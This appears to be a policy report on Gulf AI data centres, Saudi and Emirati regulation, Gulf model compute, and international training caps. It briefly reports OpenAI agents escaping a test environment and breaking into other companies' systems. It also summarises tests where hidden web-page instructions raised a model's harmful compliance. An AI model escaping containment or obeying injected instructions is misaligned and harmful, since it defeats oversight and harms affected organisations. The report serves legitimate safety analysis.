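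A second document, the draft Responsible AI Policy that SDAIA published in April 2026, could have more force. It would require private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI products to register and renew their certificates every year. The duty would apply first to large companies and high-risk sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026). Companies would also have to appoint someone to evaluate each system and others to monitor it. Access Partnership adds that the draft sorts AI systems into four risk levels, from low to critical, and sets testing and monitoring requirements.

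Humain would clearly have to register under this policy, but it is less clear whether an American company would if it only rented chips in Saudi Arabia and its engineers worked in California. The policy covers people who develop, use or publish AI applications "in Saudi Arabia", and training a model on chips located there may not count as development there. The published summaries mention no threshold for training compute. The consultation ran until June, and DGA Group's July survey did not list a final version.

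Two other Saudi regulators have some authority over data centres. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) registers cloud providers that run data centres in the kingdom. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls and monitors compliance. In July 2026 it consulted on AI guidelines that cover training data as well as finished systems. DGA Group describes those guidelines as non-binding too. Together, the Saudi regulators could learn who operates a cluster, how well the operator protects it and whether the developer uses personal data, but none has a clear duty to find out how dangerous the model is.

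### The draft Global AI Hub Law

In April 2025 CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which is mainly about jurisdiction. It would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that operate under a foreign country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025). Saudi Arabia hopes to attract foreign investors by assuring them that their data would stay under their home country's jurisdiction, as CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* explains.

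The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would hold a foreign government's own data and systems, under an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would belong to a private operator but follow the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub would let a provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved. That state's courts could give the provider orders about the content.

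Such a hub could remove one obstacle to overseeing an American developer. If an American court ordered xAI to hand over training logs from a Saudi data centre, Saudi law would no longer give the company a reason to refuse. An American safety institute might also find it easier to arrange access.

Saudi Arabia can give up its own authority, but it can't create American safety duties that Congress has not passed or extend an American statute that applies only within the United States. If SDAIA adopted its Responsible AI Policy and the hub law exempted foreign data centres from it, a training run inside an American hub could face fewer safety rules than the same run in an ordinary Saudi data centre.

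The Saudi Cabinet could end a hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons, the law's protections would then generally continue for 120 days so that customers could move their data and services elsewhere. A 50-megawatt cluster, the size Humain plans for an American customer, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 77 days. A developer could therefore start such a run after the Cabinet gave notice and finish it before the protections expired. The Cabinet could presumably act faster in an emergency, but it might have to break its agreement with the foreign state.

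The law was still a draft when CMS last described it, and no public report of its enactment had appeared by early December 2026. It would take effect 60 days after official publication. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. Humain has since received American approval for chips without the law, so the government may now see less need to pass it.

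### When the regulator is also the owner

Saudi Arabia has the same overlap between regulators and owners as Abu Dhabi. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA, as Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030* (2026) notes. He is also prime minister and chairs both Humain and its owner, the Public Investment Fund. An SDAIA official who wanted to halt a Humain project would be challenging the chairman of both SDAIA and Humain.

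State ownership does not always prevent strict regulation. In 2016 France's nuclear regulator ordered the electricity company EDF to shut down several reactors early to check their steel, even though the state owned about 85 percent of the company. The regulator's commissioners had fixed terms, and the government could not easily dismiss them for making an expensive decision. Emirati and Saudi AI officials have no comparable protection.

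Regulators would also face little outside pressure to act. Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that harms the state's reputation, so a local journalist who learned of an unsafe training run would risk prosecution by reporting it. Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* names corporate influence and competition for foreign capital as further limits on regulators in the region.

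### What a small, centralised state could do

Gulf regulators could arguably become effective quickly if their rulers wanted it. The UAE's president can issue a decree-law without a vote in an elected parliament, while the US Congress has debated frontier AI bills for years without passing one. The UAE government would also have only a few sites to watch. It could require G42 and Khazna to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP, keep the logs and give inspectors access. A few dozen specialists might be enough to enforce such a rule.

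The UAE has already forced a foreign technology company to accept its terms. In August 2010 its telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services on 11 October because the phones sent encrypted data to servers abroad. Three days before the deadline, the regulator announced that BlackBerry now complied with Emirati rules. Neither side published the terms. The government can therefore get results from a foreign company in about ten weeks, but in this case it wanted data for its security services, not public safety.

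Nuclear power is a better precedent, because an Emirati regulator helped delay one of the state's most expensive projects for safety reasons. The UAE created its nuclear regulator in 2009, before the country had any reactors, and hired William Travers, a former senior official at the American nuclear regulator, to lead it. The mostly state-owned operator of the Barakah plant applied for an operating licence in 2015, but the regulator didn't grant the first one until 2020, partly because the plant's staff needed more training.

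The UAE had strong external reasons to build a credible nuclear regulator. It needed American and South Korean technology, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited its plant, and an accident could have contaminated the Gulf. It could also copy detailed international standards. AI developers have no agreed standards of that kind, and foreign governments have not asked the UAE to create an AI safety regulator. If the United States did ask, the nuclear case suggests that the UAE could build one, but it would probably take several years.

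Hiring staff for AI oversight would be difficult because frontier developers compete for the same people and often pay very well. Gulf states can match those salaries and already have some expertise. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, is working with a Luxembourg institute on a test environment for groups of AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*. Little public information exists on how many people in the UAE or Saudi government work on AI oversight. Britain's AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

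*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a July 2025 policy brief from the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, proposed an Emirati AI safety institute that would work on security research and verification. It argued that the UAE's role as a computing hub brought new responsibilities. The Cyber Security Council's lab could grow into such an institute, but it would need a wider mandate and access to models before release.

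### Links with foreign regulators

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia belongs to the network through which safety institutes cooperate. The network was founded in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

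The network publishes guidance on evaluating models and lets institutes compare their methods, but it has no power over developers. If Gulf states joined, their officials could draw on that experience, and a foreign institute worried about a training run in Abu Dhabi would know whom to call.

In 2026 Saudi Arabia became the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI, a policy forum that meets at the OECD in Paris. In November 2026 the UAE signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries on preventing unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Neither commitment gives foreign evaluators access to models.

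### How other host states compare

The table compares the Gulf states with three other hosts. Malaysia's entry describes 2025, when Chinese companies were reportedly training large models there.

| Host state | Binding safety duty on frontier developers | Public body that tests models | Seat in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None | Security lab, apparently voluntary | No |
| Saudi Arabia | None; a draft policy would add general AI duties | None known for frontier models | No |
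| France | EU AI Act, if the developer offers the model in the EU | INESIA, the national evaluation institute | Yes |
| United Kingdom | None | AISI | Yes |
| Malaysia in 2025 | None | None known for frontier models | No |

France has the strongest combination of oversight powers, though the European Commission, rather than the French government, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer or evaluate its model. Whether the Act applies depends on where a model is sold, so training in France would add little to the Commission's power. French courts could still order the data centre to preserve evidence or stop work if another law gave them grounds.

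Britain has the opposite strengths. It has an expert institute, but the institute relies on developers' consent. Parliament could change that with a single law, whereas the UAE would need to pass a law and develop the expertise to use it.

A host state may know little about the AI training done on its territory, as a case in Malaysia shows. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown there with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. The Malaysian trade ministry said in response that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken the country's laws.

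## Could Gulf developers reach the frontier themselves?

No Gulf developer has trained a frontier model. The best Gulf model of 2026 took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a fortieth of California's threshold, and it scores well below the leading American models. It still performs surprisingly well for so little compute, and G42 may now buy enough chips to build a much more capable model. Foreign governments have the least influence over a developer whose staff, chips and customers are all in the Gulf, so the gap between these developers and the frontier matters a good deal for oversight.

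### The candidates

The strongest candidate is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models, founded in May 2025, works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*. In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models that anyone may download and use. The promised training data were missing at first, as Cornelißen noted, but by November the institute listed 21.6 terabytes of data alongside its code, its training logs and 380 intermediate copies of the models. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), discloses an unusual amount about how the institute built the models.

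G42 makes models mainly through its subsidiary Inception42. *Jais 3* (2026) describes its newest models, a joint project with the university and the American chip company Cerebras. The partners trained each finished K2 Horizon model further on Arabic instead of starting from scratch. This raised the models' average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on model size.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models. In 2023 its Falcon 180B was one of the largest open models in the world. The institute's latest release is far smaller. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the Emirati dialect and culture. The model has seven billion parameters, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad.

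Saudi Arabia's candidate is Humain, with its ALLaM models. *ALLaM* (2024) describes the original family, which went up to 70 billion parameters. Humain built its public chat service on a later version with 34 billion.

### How much compute their models used

A standard estimate of training compute is six times a model's published parameter count times its published training token count, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

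The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Only the parameters that a token uses count towards the estimate, and here they number 23.6 billion. The model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training and another 1.9 trillion in a second stage. The sum is:

6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

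The rule leaves out some computation, such as reinforcement learning, the extra processing that long documents need, and the generation of training data by other models. If a 32-billion-parameter model generated all 10 trillion synthetic tokens that the institute used, that alone would add about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, the omissions might raise the total by half, which would still leave it far below 10^26 FLOP.

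| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4% |
| K2 Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 15.0 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3% |
| Jais 3 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | K2 Horizon's, plus Arabic training | Over 2.4 × 10^24, mostly inherited | Over 2.4% |
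| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8% |
| Falcon2-11B (2024) | 11 billion | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| ALLaM 34B (2025) | 34 billion | 3 trillion (assumed) | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% |

The ALLaM row is the least certain. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) gives over 3 trillion tokens for the whole family, and some ALLaM models started from Meta's Llama 2. The token count for Falcon2-11B comes from *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). There is no token count for Falcon-Emirati, but training it on even 20 trillion tokens would have taken less than 10^24 FLOP.

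Training all six K2 Horizon models took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than the EU's threshold for a single model. Grok 4 used about 200 times as much compute as the largest K2 Horizon model. If frontier training compute has kept growing at its earlier pace, the biggest run of December 2026 would use about 2,000 times as much as that model. The first phase of Stargate UAE could repeat the K2 Horizon run in seven to ten hours.

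It is unclear where the institute trained these models. It describes a cluster of Nvidia H200 chips, shared with other work, but does not say where the cluster is. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 2,000 H200s would have taken about five weeks to train the largest model, so even the UAE's small stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have been enough. The institute also has a laboratory in Silicon Valley and could just as well have used machines in the United States.

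### How good the models are

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its index of general ability, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The same week, two Anthropic models led the index, and a Meta model came third with 62. The K2 Horizon model trailed the leader by more than 15 points, a large gap, but its predecessor had scored only 17.

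That predecessor was presumably K2-V2, from December 2025. Based on the parameters and tokens reported in *K2-V2* (2025), it used about two and a half times as much training compute as the new model. The institute therefore gained 30 points in nine months while using less training compute. A more efficient design and better data both contributed, and much of that data came from other developers' models.

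The institute's own comparisons are more flattering. The model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests long tasks with software tools, slightly above one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6, while the three closed American models in the comparison scored between 16.9 and 22.9. One of those three, Claude Sonnet 5, was not Anthropic's best model at the time, so the gap to the frontier was larger than these tables suggest.

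Independent evidence on the other candidates is thin. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) ran 23 prompts five times each through Humain's chat service, had three American models score the answers, and judged ALLaM a robust model for Arabic. A test of that size can provide some evidence about how a model handles dialects and tone, but very little about whether it could do research or break into computers.

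### Chips, money and people

Chips are the tightest constraint, mainly because so many of those bound for the Gulf will serve American companies. In November 2025, the US government approved 35,000 GB300s for G42. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in 33 days and match Grok 4's training compute in about five and a half months. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take them four and a half years.

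But G42 may not have those chips to itself. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the approval as being for Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is the expected user. Since July 2026, G42 has been free to order more chips without a licence, at least until April 2027. As far as outsiders can tell, though, it has no large cluster reserved for its own models.

Humain has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an American customer takes 50 of the 84 megawatts in its latest plan, about 12,000 chips would remain. Humain could use them to reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months if it did not rent them out. It also has an agreement to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but Phenomenal World notes that these are for data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States. If Congress created an inspectorate, its inspectors could examine a Humain model trained at one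 of the American sites.

Money is a much smaller obstacle. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $4.2 billion, and a developer would spend a lot more on experiments and salaries. But Humain, a Saudi company, already invested a comparable sum, $3 billion, in the frontier developer xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX.

It is harder to judge whether the Gulf has enough experienced researchers. The K2 Horizon logs show a team that can run a large training job and recover when it goes wrong. During the main training of the largest model, the team returned to an earlier saved copy 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the model's error rate. At one point the run restarted from the same copy more than 40 times before an engineer chose an older one. The institute has published all of this, and most frontier developers publish less.

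However, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 40 times larger, and failures become more frequent and more expensive as the number of chips grows. The institute also has little experience with reinforcement learning at frontier scale. Its largest model's reinforcement learning stage took 4.7 days. AI agents that write code and run experiments could make up for some of the missing staff, but the best agents come from American companies, which could refuse to serve a direct competitor.

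### Learning from other developers' models

A shortage of Arabic text needn't keep Gulf developers from the frontier, because general ability doesn't depend on it and they can collect English web pages and computer code like anyone else. There is far less good text in Arabic than in English. Natural Arabic text made up only about 19 percent of the material in the first stage of training for *Jais 3*, and twice as much was translated or synthetic.

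The K2 Horizon team used other developers' models as a cheaper source of training data. It had Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS write out solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, which produced 1.2 trillion tokens. For the final stage, it relied mainly on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to invent tasks and show how to complete them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It works well for catching up, and the 30-point gain is good evidence of that.

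Distillation works less well for taking the lead. A model that learns mostly by imitation tends to stay close to its teacher models in capability, and the strongest American models are closed. Their owners' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. A Gulf developer could break those terms to get better training data, but it would risk its partnerships and its access to chips. To surpass the teacher models, it would need reinforcement learning, which again requires chips.

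A developer can also skip the first stage of training by starting with an existing model. The university's researchers built *K2-Think* (2025), an earlier reasoning model, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, partly because a model of that size let them experiment quickly. Alibaba had already done most of the computing, so a regulator who counted only the Emirati team's share would have seen a small project.

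Both methods make compute thresholds less useful as a warning. A Gulf developer that started from the best open model and added a modest amount of reinforcement learning might come within a year of the frontier without doing a 10^26 FLOP training run of its own. Whether the compute used by the original developer counts towards the threshold depends on how each law treats modified models.

### Buying into American developers

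Gulf states can also get frontier AI by owning part of the companies that make it. They have been buying stakes since at least 2024, and Phenomenal World lists many of the deals.

| American developer | Gulf investors | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | $6.6 billion round, October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Purchase from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, 2024 |
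| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $13 billion round, September 2025 |
| xAI | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | $20 billion round, announced January 2026 |
| xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion, before the merger with SpaceX |

The sums in the first, third and fourth rows are for the whole round, and the Gulf funds contributed only part of each. Abu Dhabi has invested in all three developers, which suggests it wants a share of whichever one succeeds. A minority stake rarely lets an investor decide what a company trains or how it tests its models, but it does give the investor some influence when the company needs more money. Phenomenal World cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking $50 billion or more from Gulf funds in 2026.

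The services deals also suggest that Emirati companies can do without a frontier model of their own. Inception42 signed its five-year agreement to distribute OpenAI's models in the same month as it released Jais 3, so it evidently sees a use for both. OpenAI's models can do the most demanding work, while Jais 3 gives the government an open Arabic model that no foreign supplier can switch off. G42's plan to export AI services doesn't require its own frontier model either, since it could sell American models running on Emirati chips. So far the plan is mostly an ambition. EconoTimes points out that G42's announcement includes no overseas customers or revenue forecast.

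The Gulf states' spending suggests that they prefer partnership. They have put billions into American developers and into data centres that American companies will use, while their own models have cost a small fraction of that. At $3 per chip-hour for an H200, the largest K2 Horizon run would have cost about $5 million. A Gulf frontier programme would also compete with companies in which their funds hold shares.

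That preference depends on US policy, though. If a future administration cut off access to chips or American models, Gulf rulers would have a strong reason to build their own models and a capable team to start with. The cheap domestic models make most sense as insurance against such a cutoff.

### What the companies have promised on safety

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Each agreed to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed. The university, which has since produced the most capable Gulf models, did not sign, and Humain didn't exist yet.

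G42 published its framework in February 2025, setting capability thresholds for offensive hacking and help with biological weapons. As a model approaches a threshold, G42 must strengthen its safeguards against misuse and its protection of the weights. It must restrict the model's release if it can't put the necessary safeguards in place, and pause further development if it can't protect the weights well enough. An internal governance board oversees the process. As written, these commitments resemble those of American developers.

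The framework also lets G42 skip some expensive testing. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public tests than another company's model that evaluators have already found to be below a threshold, G42 may presume that its own model is below it too. This is reasonable for a developer some way behind the frontier, but it becomes less useful as G42 catches up, because fewer stronger models will have been found to be below the threshold. A G42 model at the frontier would need full tests, and G42 has not shown publicly that it can run them.

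There is little public evidence that G42 has applied the framework to a particular model. Jais 3 would be a natural case, since G42's subsidiary helped make it and released its weights. The shortcut would probably have covered Jais 3.

The Technology Innovation Institute seems not to have kept its promise to publish a frontier safety policy. METR found twelve published policies in 2025, and the institute's was not among them. The omission has few practical consequences for models as small as Falcon-Emirati. There is no public sign of a comparable framework from Humain, which needs one more because it has more chips on the way.

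The university has published safety test results rather than safety commitments. Its institute gave the largest K2 Horizon model 254 harmful tasks, such as running malicious code, to carry out with software tools. The model gave usable help with about 42 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. When the harmful instructions were hidden in a web page or file, K2 Horizon's figure rose to about 62 percent. *K2-Horizon* calls the problem "shallow safety", meaning the model recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions.

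Those tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The seven risk areas in the institute's chat tests include cybersecurity and jailbreaks, but not loss of control. A separate set covers requests about Emirati institutions and members of the royal family, and the model refused 99.5 percent of the harmful ones. Refusals offer limited protection in an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The institute deserves credit for publishing poor results, but it released the model at the same time, and no outside body had to approve the release.

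### What it would take, and how it would show

Reaching the frontier now takes far more compute than passing 10^26 FLOP. G42 could pass 10^26 FLOP within months if it reserved 35,000 modern chips for the run. To complete a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in six months, it would need about 320,000 chips and 640 to 990 megawatts, which is most or all of the planned Stargate UAE cluster. That cluster isn't due before 2028, and by then the largest runs may be several times bigger. A Gulf developer is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier before 2028 unless progress comes to depend much less on compute.

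After that, a Gulf developer could reach the frontier if several things happened together. Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would have to give its own developer a cluster that it could otherwise rent to an American company at a good price. The United States would have to keep supplying each new generation of chips, or fail to notice what they were for. The developer would need a few hundred people who had worked on frontier training and reinforcement learning. The country's rulers would also have to decide that owning a frontier model was worth straining relations with their American partners. A dispute with Washington could give them a reason to build one, but it could also cut off the supply of chips, so the risk to oversight might be greatest just after a large delivery.

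The clearest early sign would be OpenAI giving up part of Stargate UAE without another American company taking its place, which would free tens of thousands of chips for Emirati use. Other signs would be orders for large, tightly connected clusters with no named customer, and the hiring of senior reinforcement learning researchers.

Observers would also get some warning from the models themselves. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have to use more than 400 billion parameters per token, about 18 times as many as K2 Horizon, to reach 10^26 FLOP in ordinary training. A Gulf release anywhere near that size, or one that clearly beat the open models it had learned from, would mean that its developer had found much more compute.

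Outsiders can make these estimates only because the university publishes its parameters, token counts and logs. American developers stopped publishing such details as their models became more valuable. If the institute in Abu Dhabi also stopped while Emirati chip orders were growing, foreign governments would have good reason to ask what it was training.

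## How would offshore compute affect an international limit on training?

A gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi could exceed the cap on training compute proposed in one detailed draft treaty in under an hour. It would need four to six months to match what will probably be the largest training runs of late 2026, so other governments would have some time to react. The cap is only a proposal. The United States and China have talked about AI incidents and military uses, but they have announced nothing about the size of training runs. If they agreed on a limit, someone would also have to enforce it at each large foreign data centre.

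### Proposals to slow training

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not call for one now.

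The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

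*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law in November. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants Washington to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls.

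Congress could extend rules of this kind to American developers' foreign clusters. An international cap on training would depend much more on host states, because it would also have to bind developers who are not subject to American law.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. China's official account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), described the same two measures and mentioned no limit on development.

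A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also told American companies at the time to press ahead, in Basu's summary. But the dialogue continued, and before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

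The main AI result that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. Bessent also called America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

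Shared testing methods and an alert channel could be a first step towards a training limit, because each side would learn how the other measures danger. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger step.

### What a full treaty might require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They believe companies are likely to lose control of AI much more capable than humans, and want governments to forbid building such AI until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

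The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Member states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep almost all of them in monitored facilities. They would also restrict research into better training methods. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

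Outside the monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the cap, so a small hidden cluster would gain its owner very little.

The cap is low by current standards. The largest K2 Horizon model used more than twice as much compute as the cap allows, so the treaty would bar Abu Dhabi's university from repeating work it has already published. Even Humain's much smaller ALLaM 34B would have needed approval.

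*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a different design, in which the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate first. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then receive reports of how much computation each large cluster performed. It would agree limits with the member states and could lower them as training methods improved. Data centre owners would also report to an agency in their home country. For Stargate UAE, that could mean an Emirati agency if G42 owns the chips, even though American companies would operate them.

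Both designs would deny advanced chips to states that refused to join. Neither has the political support it would need, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### More governments, more places to train

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Large clusters in third countries could shorten the second delay, because a new developer would not have to build its own first.

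Pilz roughly estimates that an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90 percent of the world's AI compute. But Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of chips outside the agreement. If the world has the equivalent of 44 million H100s, even 1 percent is 440,000, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 95 minutes.

Developers could also move a run that had already begun. To resume training, they need the model's weights and the training software's running record of its adjustments, which together take up roughly 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with two trillion parameters, that is 28 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in a little over six hours. If a government halted the run in Texas, the developers might continue it in a country outside the agreement.

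American law could forbid an American company to move a training run to a country outside the agreement. It would have less effect on a new company that former employees set up abroad, or on a local developer that had obtained a copy of its model. The International Whaling Commission had a similar problem in the 1970s, when ships such as the *Sierra* sailed under the flags of non-member states and ignored its quotas. Moving a large training run is harder than changing a ship's flag because few countries have suitable clusters, but each new gigawatt site adds a possible destination.

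Inspectors would also need access to offshore data centers. Nuclear inspectors work under a separate agreement with each country, and AI inspectors would probably need the same. At Stargate UAE, they would need the Emirati government's permission to enter and the American operators' help to read the logs. China would want to inspect the site itself or have it inspected by someone it trusts. But the campus is near an air base that hosts American troops, and the US government might not want Chinese inspectors there even if the UAE agreed.

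### How quickly a state could break out

Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to produce a weapon after it stopped obeying the rules. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen this period from two or three months to about a year. For AI, an existing cluster makes breakout fast.

A gigawatt cluster of 323,000 to 500,000 modern chips performs between 3.2 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 useful operations a second. Dividing the cap by that speed gives the time:

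- With 500,000 chips, 10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^20) = 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.
- With 323,000 chips, 10^24 ÷ (3.23 × 10^20) = about 3,100 seconds, or 52 minutes.

| Possible cap | Time at 200 MW | Time at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft) | 3 to 4 hours | 33 to 52 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU AI Act's threshold) | 28 to 43 hours | 6 to 9 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 12 to 18 days | 2.3 to 3.6 days |
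| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for December 2026) | 1.6 to 2.5 years | 4 to 6 months |

A state could break the limit without building anything dangerous. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be weaker than many that already exist, so the first hour of a violation would matter mainly as a signal. A state starting from scratch would need months on a gigawatt cluster to overtake the best models of late 2026.

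But the state could start from the strongest open model available, rather than from scratch, and use the whole cluster to improve it through reinforcement learning. The four to six months in the table would then be an overestimate, though nobody can say by how much, because that would depend on the model and the quality of the training tasks.

Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk. They estimate that if governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, it might take a state a decade or more to build what it needed. They would instead keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a violator. Member states would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means. Sanctions usually take much longer than a few days to change a government's mind, so for a cluster of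 this size they would work better as a threat made in advance than as a response.

A technical lock on chips might give governments more time. In 2024, RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp described a system in which a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. A one-week licence would let a gigawatt cluster perform 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the chips stopped, so a strict cap would need licences that lasted hours or minutes. Governments would also have to overcome Nvidia's opposition to such locks.

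### Checking compliance

#### Counting the chips

An inventory of AI chips would start at the factories. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the special memory they use, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to its data centre. Chips already in use would be much harder to find. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

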